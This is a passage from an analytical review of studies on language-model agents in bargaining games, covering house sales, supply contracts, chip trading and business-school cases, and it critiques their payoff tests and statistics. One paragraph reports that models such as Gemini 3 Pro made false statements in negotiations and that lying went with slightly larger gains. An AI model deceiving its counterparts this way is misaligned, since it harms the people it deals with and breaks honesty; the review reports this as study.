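where T is the number of rounds. The quantity 1.32/|a| is the time between the curve's two sharpest bends, when the offers are moving at two-thirds of their top speed or more. In a five-round negotiation, a = 1 gives an index of 0.74, meaning that the agent squeezes most of its concession into about a quarter of the time. With a = 0.3 the index is 0.12, and the agent concedes steadily almost throughout.

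Elsewhere the paper describes the index as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede. By that description, an agent that never concedes should score 1, but the formula ignores b, the size of the concession, so it can give such an agent almost any score. When GPT-4.1 mini's buyers could send messages, their offers centred on $225,000 and their deals typically closed at that price, so they can hardly have conceded at all. Yet they scored 0.008, which Shah and colleagues read as a sign of over-compliance.

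The fits are fragile because the negotiations lasted only about five or six turns, which is very little data for a curve with four adjustable numbers. For people, Shah and colleagues report an average of 5.1 turns in the numbers-only version, whereas Heddaya and colleagues counted 29.2. Shah and colleagues also treat d as an opening offer in places, and conclude from it that people open near the midpoint while models open at extremes. But the median d is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers, so if d were the opening offer, buyers would have opened above sellers. Heddaya and colleagues found early offers as low as $170,000 from buyers and as high as $270,000 from sellers. The prices are much better evidence than either measure of concession.

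### Market facts and bargaining power

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompts that gave one or both parties a strong or weak position. A strong seller's house was in high demand, while a weak seller faced a recession and wanted to sell "come what may". A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had a growing family and no other option. The researchers ran every version with and without the description of the house and the nearby sales.

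If bargaining power matters, the price should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and higher with a weak buyer than with a strong one. The table gives both differences in median price for negotiations with messages, so a positive number means the price moved in the expected direction.

| Model | Strong seller minus weak seller: with facts, without | Weak buyer minus strong buyer: with facts, without |
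|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0, $0 | +$3,800, $0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0, $0 | $0, +$4,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0, $0 | $0, −$2,500 |
| o4-mini | −$8,700, $0 | −$1,200, $0 |

Eleven of the sixteen differences are zero, and three of the other five have the wrong sign. Shah and colleagues take this as a failure to use leverage. But the seller's limit stayed at $225,000 and the buyer's at $235,000 in every version. An agent that followed only its stated numbers would have no reason to behave differently, so the zeros could equally show that these agents weren't swayed by a story.

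The stories did carry some information, since a buyer with other options loses less by walking away. But the prompt didn't include the value of those options, and a sharper test would give it in dollars. If the buyer could get an equally good house for $228,000, it should pay no more than that for this one. That lower limit would move the midpoint of the bargaining range from $230,000 to $226,500.

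Taking away the market facts had a larger effect for some models. With the facts, GPT-4.1 mini's median price ranged from $230,000 to $233,800 across the six versions, and without them it was $225,000 in all six. o4-mini's prices reached $235,000 in two versions with the facts and stayed at $225,000 without them. Neither party's payoffs had changed. But the nearby sales are useful evidence of what the other side might accept, so taking them out removes information as well as wording. The facts can't fully explain the higher prices, because GPT-4.1 mini had them in the main experiment too and still settled at $225,000.

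### A supply contract with a theoretical yardstick

The house experiments can show that an agent's behaviour changed, but not how much it should have changed given the payoffs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a game in which this can be calculated. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it to the public for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The best quantity equals average demand. After allowing for unsold stock and missed sales, it gives an expected surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The payment determines how the supplier and retailer divide that surplus.

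A buyer with high demand wants to appear to have low demand, because a seller who expects a smaller surplus will ask for less. The benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, takes this into account. Each party makes its best choice given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's offers. If the seller opens, it proposes a contract that suits a high-demand buyer. A low-demand buyer refuses and then asks for slightly fewer units than it would ideally want, which a high-demand buyer wouldn't find worth copying. The theory predicts agreement after 1.25 rounds on average.

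Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in 240 negotiations, for a total of 2,160. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available surplus before any deduction for delay, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds.

Some of the extra time may come from where sellers started. Those who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. A contract for 60 units would realise only about 83% of the possible surplus with high demand and 62% with low. Liang and Xu interpret the average as sellers planning for average demand, but it could also arise if some sellers opened at 80 and others at 40. The agents corrected most of the error as they bargained, and final contracts averaged 74 units for high demand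 and 41 for low.

### Putting a number on patience

In the Gemini experiment described earlier, the prompts called the agents patient or busy without attaching a payoff loss to delay. Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor and told both agents both numbers. Because they varied only these numbers, their experiment directly tests the payoff effect. The predictions below follow from their published deviations.

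| Buyer's and seller's discount factors | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

Between the last two rows, the buyer's share rises by 31 percentage points, about two-fifths of the predicted 78. The agents responded to their payoffs, but something kept the deals near an equal split. People in the bargaining experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich responded about half as much as theory predicts, so the agents' weak response is not unusual.

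The agents' behavior in the second row is harder to justify. Cutting the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share did not fall. The agents seem to have reacted only when one side was far less patient than the other.

An agent's owner could profit by understating the agent's patience. Suppose each round of delay reduces a deal's value to the buyer by 10%, a factor of 0.9, but the owner tells both agents that the factor is 0.7. Buyers running five of the nine models did better on average when the prompt understated their patience, although in theory this weakens the buyer. They closed sooner or more often, or got better terms. Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates the gains.

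A further 540 negotiations had no discounting. The prompts mentioned neither discount factors nor time pressure, and delay did not reduce payoffs. Compared with games where both factors were 0.9, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the share that ended in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. Efficiency barely changed. Bargaining for longer is a sensible response when delay doesn't reduce payoffs, but it could also be a response to the missing words, since the change removed both the discounting and the words describing it.

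### The same contract without messages

In another 2,160 negotiations, the agents could send only offers, acceptances and refusals. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the average length rose from 2.98 rounds to 3.15, and efficiency fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The three most capable models still agreed every time without messages. The three weakest accounted for most of the lost deals, and their agreement rate fell from 96.8% to 90.6%, so messages had helped the weaker models reach a deal.

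The next table gives the buyer's share of the surplus when each model bargained with its own copy.

| Model | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53% | 50% |

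Liang and Xu report that the order of the providers stayed the same when messages were removed, with OpenAI's buyers getting the least and Alibaba's the most. This is true of the three flagship models. Averaged over each provider's three models, however, the share going to OpenAI's buyers rises from 40% to 52% without messages and the share going to Google's falls from 50% to 46%, so the two swap places. GPT-4o mini accounts for much of the change. It accepted a loss-making contract in 36% of its deals with messages, so its average share may reflect bad arithmetic more than any preference.

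With messages but without discounting, the order did hold, at 40% for OpenAI, 49% for Google and 73% for Alibaba.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between flagship models than for a difference between providers. Qwen3-Max gave its buyers 91% and GPT-5.2 gave its buyers about 40%, with or without conversation. Liang and Xu contrast such results with a large negotiation competition in which warm wording affected outcomes. Agents in that competition could talk freely, whereas here each message accompanied a formal offer.

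When the agents could not exchange messages, the prompts still called them buyer and seller, listed the buyer's "private advantage" and the seller's "information disadvantage", and stated that whoever proposes gets the larger share. A relabelled version could call them Party A and Party B. If Qwen3-Max still gave 91% to the party that knows the demand, the word "buyer" would not be the cause.

### What a difference between models can reveal

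Liang and Xu also had the three flagships bargain with one another. The table combines these results with the earlier results for copies. Each figure is the buyer's share, averaged over 240 negotiations with messages.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

They rank Gemini as the strongest buyer because it took 67% on average when it bought from the other two models, against 60% for Qwen3-Max. But these averages cover different sellers. Gemini's includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, which sells cheaply, while Qwen3-Max's leaves out purchases from its own copy. Against each seller, Qwen3-Max gets the largest share of any buyer, although its five-point lead over Gemini against GPT-5.2 could be chance.

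Qwen3-Max was thus the toughest buyer and by far the softest seller. Skill should help a model in both roles, so settling on low prices in both suggests a fixed idea of what the goods should cost, or a leaning towards buyers, rather than skill. Liang and Xu found that as a seller it mostly responded with its cost plus a margin, which fits the first explanation. Gemini was close to GPT-5.2 as a seller and clearly better as a buyer, so skill could explain their difference.

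Every model had the same prompts, rules and payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain why the buyer gets 91% of the surplus when two copies of one model bargain and 38% when two copies of another do. The difference must come from the models, and a model's tendencies come largely from its training. This is the strongest evidence so far that training affects how agents divide the surplus, and it doesn't depend on knowing what a perfectly rational agent would do.

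These results don't identify which part of training is responsible for the differences between developers' models. The developers use different pretraining text, example answers, human ratings and rewards, and their models also differ in size and design. Liang and Xu argue that training on human preferences can't be a universal explanation, because it should push every provider's models in the same direction. That rules out a single shared effect, but each company collects its own ratings, and training on them could produce different tendencies. Alibaba's Qwen models range from 53% to 91%, so even one company's models don't share a single tendency. Separating the causes would require models that share a base model and differ in only one later stage of training.

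A gap in ability could also explain part of the difference. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other flagships, the contracts realised 92% to 94% of the possible surplus, compared with at least 98% when either of them sold to it. Qwen3-Max may have chosen quantities badly as well as asking for too little.

### Whether stronger models bargain better

Shah and colleagues say that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, and Liang and Xu say that capability creates value, but the two claims conflict less than they seem to. The house negotiation has a fixed surplus, and each model faced only its own copy, so the price might not move even if both copies became better negotiators. Four small models from one developer are also a narrow basis for a claim about better models in general.

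In the supply contract, a badly chosen quantity wastes surplus, so skill can raise the total. Between the three weakest models and the flagships, efficiency rose from 91.0% to 98.9%, and the share of deals in which one party accepted a loss fell from 19.2% to zero. Most of those losses came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that don't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is in the same tier but does reason, and it made loss-making deals only 2.9% of the time. In the five-party negotiations described earlier, GPT-5.4 Mini also made losing deals much less often when it could reason, so reasoning may matter more than general strength here.

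Taking a larger share from an opponent is a separate ability, and the evidence on it is thin. Against the same opponent, GPT-5.2 took 3 to 10 percentage points more than GPT-5 mini as a buyer and 7 to 14 more as a seller, but this compares only two models from one company. Across companies, Qwen3-Max created nearly all the available surplus when it bargained with its copy, yet it kept only 21% when it sold to Gemini and 34% when it sold to GPT-5.2. To settle the question, researchers would need to pair weak and strong models from several developers with the same opponents, and have each model both buy and sell.

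## People and models in the same bargaining game

Comparing language-model agents with people who play the same bargaining game may not show whether the agents are responding to their payoffs. People have their own bargaining habits, and an agent that behaves like them may have learned those habits instead.

### Trading coloured chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00.

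The players take turns proposing a swap, such as six red chips for eight green ones, and cannot send messages. The other two accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. After nine proposals, each player earns the increase in its chips' value. The people received $4 plus their gain from one of their two games.

In one printed game, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 and red chips at $0.10 accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones, a gain of 9 × $0.20 = $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red. That trade would have gained the first player $2.00, but they had only one red chip left.

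To put games with different values on one scale, the researchers calculated the largest total gain available in each. If v is a player's value for a colour and a is the number of chips of that colour the player ends with, the calculation maximises

the sum of v × a, over all players and colours.

The number of chips of each colour must stay the same, and no player may end up worse off than at the start. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds the maximum.

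Suppose there are only blue and green chips. All three players value green at $0.50, but they value blue at $0.20, $0.60 and $0.90 respectively. Blue chips should go to the third player, who values them most but has only ten green chips to pay with. The first player would give up ten blue chips for four green, and the second would give up five blue for six green. The third player then gains 15 × $0.90 − 10 × $0.50 = $8.50, which is the ceiling for this game, and the other two gain nothing. The ceiling measures only the total gain, regardless of who receives it.

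The researchers replayed each human game from the same starting values with groups of three copies of one model. They also ran groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming that the others will accept anything that benefits them. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out the private values inconsistent with that response. The table gives the average share of the ceiling that each kind of group achieved.

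| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The difference between people and GPT-4o is not statistically significant in any version. The Bayesian agents did best, but they had ideal opponents, because every player in their groups accepted any trade that benefited it. They might do worse with people who refuse small gains.

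### Similar totals from different trades

The proposals differed much more. These are the averages for the three-colour game, counting a refused proposal's gain as what the proposer would have earned if it had been accepted.

| Players | Proposer's gain: accepted, refused | Chips offered per chip requested: accepted, refused |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21, $1.83 | 1.04, 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44, $0.35 | 1.77, 0.92 |
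| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33, $0.53 | 1.39, 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17, $3.39 | 0.94, 0.78 |

In completed trades, GPT-4o gave almost nine chips for every five it received, and earned about a third as much per trade as a human proposer. Other copies of the model readily accepted its offers. People asked for more and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often refused.

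GPT-4o's groups still matched the human total because the total adds up the gains of all three players. If a trade creates $2, the total rises by $2 whether the proposer keeps $1.60 or $0.20. Each copy also proposes three times and responds to six proposals from the others, so it tends to get back as a responder what it gives away as a proposer. An evaluator who compared only totals would conclude that GPT-4o could stand in for a human trader. In a group with two Bayesian agents, the same generosity would probably cost it money, but Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups.

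The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's generosity comes from training on cooperative dialogue, from caution, or from a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Poor arithmetic could also explain part of it. The prompt told the models never to propose a trade that would lose them money, yet both sometimes did, and Gemini's accepted proposals in the two-colour game lost it about $0.30 on average. Before submitting a proposal, people saw what their chips would be worth after the trade. The models' prompt gave them this figure only when they were responding, so they had to calculate it themselves when proposing. Including the figure in both prompts would show how much of the apparent generosity is miscalculation.

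Qian and colleagues interpret the human trades, which cluster around one chip for one chip, as a sign of fairness. The payoffs recommend nearly the same thing. Take a player who values blue at $0.90 and offers x green chips for ten blue. Another player gains from this if it values blue below x/20 dollars, so the chance that at least one of the two others gains is

1 − ((1 − x/20) / 0.9)².

If the trade is accepted, the proposer gains 9 − 0.5x dollars, where x is the number of green chips offered. Multiplying this by the probability of acceptance gives an expected gain of $2.82 at nine green chips and $2.77 at ten. A player who cares only about money should therefore offer nine green for ten blue, but an even swap lowers the expected gain by only five cents. The Bayesian agents have no preference for fairness, and their accepted trades averaged 0.94 chips given for each one received.

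People and Bayesian agents thus traded at similar ratios, but the Bayesian agents earned more than twice as much per accepted proposal. The people must have swapped fewer chips at a time or chosen less profitable pairs of colours.

The ratio alone can be misleading. About 90% of the offers from two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, swapped exactly one chip for one other chip. By ratio, that would make them the most human-like models in the study, but they created much less surplus than people did.

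### What colours remove and what they leave

Few people or models would start out valuing a blue chip above a red one. The game also has no buyer, seller or messages, so habits that depend on knowing what bread or houses cost, or on giving way to a persuasive message, are unlikely to affect play.

Players still bring the idea of a fair trade to the game. Anyone who has swapped stickers or playing cards knows the convention of one for one, and a model can learn it from text. When values are private, trading equal numbers is weak evidence of equal gains, but equal numbers are easy to see and agree on. Some people also used the colours to simplify the task. In a survey afterwards, 55 responses described a strategy based on colour, 56 described collaboration and 112 described maximising profit. None of these strategies correlated with earnings.

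Green is the only colour with a publicly known value, so a player who prefers to hold it may like the certainty, or may associate the colour with dollar bills. Making purple the public colour in half of the games would separate these explanations. Another cue is the instruction in the models' prompt that their trades should be "incentive compatible and individually rational", a phrase from economics textbooks.

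Changing the payoffs would test the habit of even swaps more directly. If green chips were worth $1.00 each, a player who values blue chips at $0.90 would lose a dollar by trading ten green for ten blue, and should offer only four or five green instead. A player who still proposed even swaps would be following the convention rather than the payoffs. This test would work equally well on people and models.

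### Business-school cases

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) used realistic cases from a negotiation course for business students. One case concerns the price of a property, another the terms of a senior marketing job. The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13 after checks that included whether a model walked away when no deal was possible. They conclude that GPT-5 matches or outperforms trained business students.

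Its ranking of models works somewhat like a chess rating, but it uses the size of each win. Let d be model i's share of the surplus minus model j's. The expected value of d is

tanh(η/2), where η = θi − θj + γx + φ.

Here θ is a model's skill, x is 1 or −1 depending on who speaks first, γ is the advantage of speaking first, and φ is the advantage of i's role in that case. If i's skill is 0.4 higher and neither speaking order nor role matters, d is about 0.20, or a split of roughly 60 to 40. Fitting all the negotiations together keeps a model from ranking highly just because it often had the better role.

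The published skill scores are hard to reconcile with this formula. GPT-5's lead of 0.0034 over Gemini 2.5 Flash would mean their shares differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5 took an average of 58% of the surplus against the other models and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 49%. The average shares are safer to rely on, and they also put GPT-5 first, ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro at 55%.

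The human data come from 167 sessions at an elite American business school.

| Case | Who negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term consulting job, six issues | 23 pairs of students; copies of each model | Share of possible surplus: students 87%, GPT-5 96%, Claude Opus 4.5 80% |
| Property, price only | Students selling to GPT-5, 89 sessions | GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus |
| Marketing job, seven issues | Students in either role against GPT-5, 55 sessions | Students took 54% of the surplus |

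The last two results come from balanced subsets of 68 and 40 completed deals. In the property case, students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. No students bargained with each other over the property, so the 60% could reflect a buyer's advantage in that case as well as GPT-5's skill.

In the marketing case, GPT-5 had extra prompts telling it to privately track the other side's priorities and plan each message. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. Their lead was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for their share, 44.5% to 62.9%, is too wide to show that the students and GPT-5 were equally good.

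The consulting case gives the fairest comparison, because students negotiated with students and models with copies of themselves. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more surplus than the students. Six other models created significantly less, but with the extra planning prompts, none of the six differed significantly from the students.

Zhu and colleagues also had another language model read each transcript and count false statements, using the facts in each side's prompt as the truth. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.40 false statements per message, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.34 and Grok 4 averaged 0.11. In cases with several issues, the side that made more false statements tended to take more of the surplus, but the link was small. Each extra false statement per message went with a gain of about 3 percentage points, so the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 would correspond to only about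 1 point.

The measure of computation is more relevant to whether agents use their payoffs. After each multi-issue deal, both sides reported their own score, and the researchers counted how often the reports exactly matched the actual scores. GPT-5.2 was right every time. Grok 3 was right in 15% of cases but took 50% of the surplus, while o4-mini, set to reason at length, was right in 96% and took 37%. Across all the multi-issue deals that benefited both sides, the more accurate side did not take a detectably larger share.

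An agent that gets the final sum wrong may still have pushed for the right issues, either because it read its points or because it guessed from the issue names. In the marketing case, the points mostly match what the issue names suggest, as in version 1 of the salary example. Remote work is a partial exception, because the scoring can give both sides more points for more time in the office. In one printed negotiation, an agent playing the candidate readily accepts no remote days, which suggests that it read its points. But one transcript is weak evidence, especially since the employer may already have asked for no remote days.

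Because the cases are realistic, it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-5's performance comes from familiarity. Business schools have long used such cases, and models may have read similar ones, or advice on how to negotiate them. The students had also spent a semester learning this kind of advice. Relabelling the issues for both students and models would show how much familiarity contributes. Familiarity would account for GPT-5's lead if the lead disappeared, and an equal fall in the students' results would show that people depend on it too.

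### When the other side is a machine

How people bargain also depends on who they are bargaining with. In March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 participants in Osaka divide 100 points over up to three stages (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026). The first player makes an offer, which the second can refuse and counter. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer. Each stage of delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

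Two players who care only about points should agree on an opening offer of 16, found by working backwards from the last stage. In that stage the first player could keep all 100, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 after two delays. In the middle stage the second player must therefore offer 60, which is also worth 60 × 0.6 = 36, and keep 40, which is worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.

A third of the participants played against one another, and the rest played against GPT-5.4. For half of those who faced GPT-5.4, the model's points could also determine another participant's payment.

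| Counterpart | Average opening offer by people | Equal splits offered, out of 130 | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 9 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4, with a possible human beneficiary | 38.3 | 11 | 98% |

People offered less to GPT-5.4 than to another person. The AI label accounts for only part of this gap, because the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent's points earned nobody any money, so someone who cares about other people's earnings had no reason to be generous to it. Adding a human beneficiary gave such people some reason to be generous, but the average offer hardly changed. The instructions had mentioned only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some people may not have realised that their offers could affect someone else's payment.

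The beneficiary did affect how people responded to low offers. When refusing GPT-5.4's low offers could cost another participant money, people accepted almost all of them. The test for this comparison treats each decision as independent, although each person made several, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

Because of these differences, evaluators have no single human baseline for a model. The chip traders knew they were playing with people, while the business students bargained with a model. If the students treated it as the Osaka participants treated GPT-5.4, their results reflect attitudes to machines as well as bargaining skill.

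### What resemblance to people can show

GPT-5.4 seemed to bargain much like people in the Osaka game. It opened with an offer of 40 in 128 of its 130 games without a beneficiary, which was between the average people offered it and the average they offered each other. It accepted 83% of people's offers below 50, and people accepted 86% of its offers below 50. Each time it refused an opening offer in these games, it made a counteroffer that would have given it fewer points than the offer it had refused. People did the same all 18 times they refused its opening offers.

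These choices all depart from the play that the stated payoffs imply. People may make them because they care about fairness or expect others to. GPT-5.4 may have learned the pattern from accounts of human bargaining, or it may have made a mistake. An agent that worked backwards correctly but failed to discount the second player's 40 points in the middle stage would also open at 40.

Changing the payoffs could separate these explanations. If the first player kept 80% of its points after each delay instead of 60%, the same backward reasoning would lead to an opening offer of 8. An agent that forgot the discount would offer 20, and an agent with a fixed habit would still offer 40.

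Fu and colleagues kept the discount factors the same throughout, so they observed the match between GPT-5.4 and people at only one set of payoffs. If changing these factors led people to lower their average offer from 42 to 35 while GPT-5.4 stayed at 40, the original match would have hidden the fact that only people were responding to the payoffs.

An agent can also follow its payoffs without resembling people. The Bayesian agents in the chip game only maximised expected gain, and their proposals earned far more than human ones. Anbarci and Feltovich found that people respond only weakly to changes in disagreement payoffs, and the human prices in the house negotiation may have followed the nearby sales. A model that copied people perfectly would also copy their weak responses and any habit of following nearby prices, so a base model can predict human choices well without weighing payoffs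 of its own.

Resemblance to people is useful for other purposes. An agent that can predict which offers people tend to refuse can avoid losing deals with them, and a company testing a negotiation procedure may want simulated customers who behave like real ones. To study responses to payoffs, the best use of a human sample is to change the payoffs in the same way for people and agents and compare how far each group's offers move. If both groups lower their offers by seven points, the agents respond to that change as strongly as people do, even if the agents started from an offer that no person would make.

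## Agents that know the other side's payoffs

Telling an agent its opponent's payoffs is another way to test what drives its offers. An agent that follows its own payoffs can use this information to work out which demands it can meet with little loss to itself and how far it can push. The information is of no use to an agent that splits everything evenly or gives way whenever its opponent complains.

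### Buying a car with a list of the seller's priorities

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, colour and warranty. They drew each side's weights on these terms at random, except that the buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one.

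At every turn, an informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible, with advice to use the critical items as leverage. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A side scored 0 if it did no better than with no deal, and 1 if it got its ideal contract.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
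| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, more than three standard errors. The seller's score fell by 0.044, about 1.7 standard errors, which could be noise. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. These results are good evidence that the list didn't help sellers, but only weak evidence that it harmed them.

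The scores must cover only completed deals, because their standard errors are too small for failures to have been counted as zero. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average with Qwen is 0.56 when the seller is informed and 0.57 when neither side has a list, so the buyer's gain disappears. With DeepSeek, informing the seller hardly changed the failure rate, and the buyer's gain remains.

The lists did make the deals more efficient. A contract is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In a second experiment with Qwen, giving both sides a list reduced the average distance to the nearest efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents therefore made some use of the information, but the agent that had it did not reliably get the gain.

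### What the agents believed and what they gave away

Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. At each turn, another language model read this reasoning and recorded which terms the agent thought the other side cared about and which direction it thought the other side preferred on each. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most heavily weighted and the direction was right. The informed buyers' accuracy had passed 0.7 by halfway through the negotiation. In one printed trace, the buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a Sedan and annual service, which were the seller's three most heavily weighted terms.

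This test is easy for an informed agent because the answers are in its prompt, but the results do show that the agents hadn't overlooked the list. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, but they could have guessed some answers from the roles, for example, that a car seller wants a higher price.

Cosentino and colleagues then compared each agent's concessions with its gains. For each term that an agent mentioned, d is +1 if it believed that the other side wanted a higher value and −1 if a lower one. Δ is the change in the agent's own offer, as a fraction of its permitted range. The concession and the agent's own gain are

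c = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms mentioned,

g = the average of s × Δ over the agent's own heaviest terms,

where s is +1 if the agent itself wants a higher value and −1 if a lower one.

Suppose price and trade-in value are the two terms that carry the most weight for the seller. The seller lowers its price from $40,000 to $37,000 because it thinks the buyer wants a lower price. The cut is a tenth of the price range, so the concession is 0.1. If the seller also cuts the trade-in value from $6,000 to $4,000, a fifth of the trade-in range, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.05, and it has traded one term for another. If it leaves the trade-in value alone, its own gain is −0.05.

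When agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get less back for its concessions than the other did. However, the measure is harsh because both sides care about price, so an ordinary price concession nearly always counts as a loss. It is also calculated one turn at a time, so it misses any compensation that arrives with the other side's next offer.

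The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a better price in return. Their average price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

Some of this softness may come from the prompt, which told both agents that "making a deal is important" and that they should seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable. A seller that yields on the warranty may be following those instructions rather than a habit from training.

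The researchers also tried to force the agents to trade one term for another. Before each offer, a template required the agent to name a term to concede, a term to demand and a package combining them. The template made no clear difference to efficiency. In one printed exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each package made sense alone, but the seller's undid the buyer's. Among informed Qwen agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% with the template, though this could be chance, since two runs of the same uninformed condition without it had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

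### Opening prices and soft sellers

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price followed the first price either side proposed. It was only weakly related to how much weight the buyer or the seller put on price. The weights should matter more if the agents are trading well across issues.

The agents couldn't have followed the weights exactly, because the printed prompts give them only the three tiers of importance. The correlation also doesn't prove that the opening price caused the final one, because the agents chose their own first offers, as in NegotiationArena.

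Qwen's sellers tended to make offers on the side of the range that they believed the buyer preferred, while its buyers leaned away from the side they believed the seller preferred. DeepSeek's sellers and buyers both leaned towards the side they believed the other party preferred, so only the sellers behaved the same way in both models.

The experiment doesn't show that the word "seller" caused this, because the role also came with different payoffs and limits. The buyer could offer $20,000 to $45,000 and the seller $25,000 to $55,000. The middle of the overlap, $35,000, is 40% of the way from the buyer's worst price to its best, but only 33% of the way for the seller. The study's measure would also class a $35,000 offer as more accommodating if it came from the seller. The permitted delivery times favour the buyer even more. These differences in range therefore explain some of the sellers'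 apparent softness.

The scales can't explain why buyers usually won the disputes over models and warranties, where both sides had the same options. Speaking order might contribute, since the buyer takes the odd-numbered turns in the printed traces and may always have spoken first.

A cleaner test would drop price and the other terms with unequal ranges, draw both sides' weights from the same distribution, and choose the first speaker at random. The experimenter could then swap the labels "buyer" and "seller". If the party called the seller still gave up more, the label would be the cause.

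### Inferring, stating and acting

An agent may fail to use the other side's payoffs because it never worked them out, can't state what it worked out, or doesn't act on those conclusions. Sobotka and colleagues measured these three failures separately. They used two-action games, a form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor, so their results apply to bargaining only indirectly.

To find out what a model had inferred about its opponent, researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact, such as how often the opponent plays A, from the model's internal numbers just before it answers. They then asked the model to state the same fact in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five tests, so asking an agent about its opponent can understate what it has inferred.

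A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the two-action games, when the researchers altered the model's internal numbers to suggest a different opponent, its play moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

Inference about the opponent was less accurate when it required more steps. When the prompt described two possible opponents by how often each played A, probes of the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When the opponents differed in their payoffs instead, a model first had to work out how each would play, and accuracy sometimes fell close to chance. The payoff version is the most like bargaining, where an agent has to guess the other side's payoffs from its offers.

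Yet the larger models chose the best reply more often in this version than in the easiest one. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves. A negotiator can likewise notice that the other side never moves on price, and respond to that, without knowing why.

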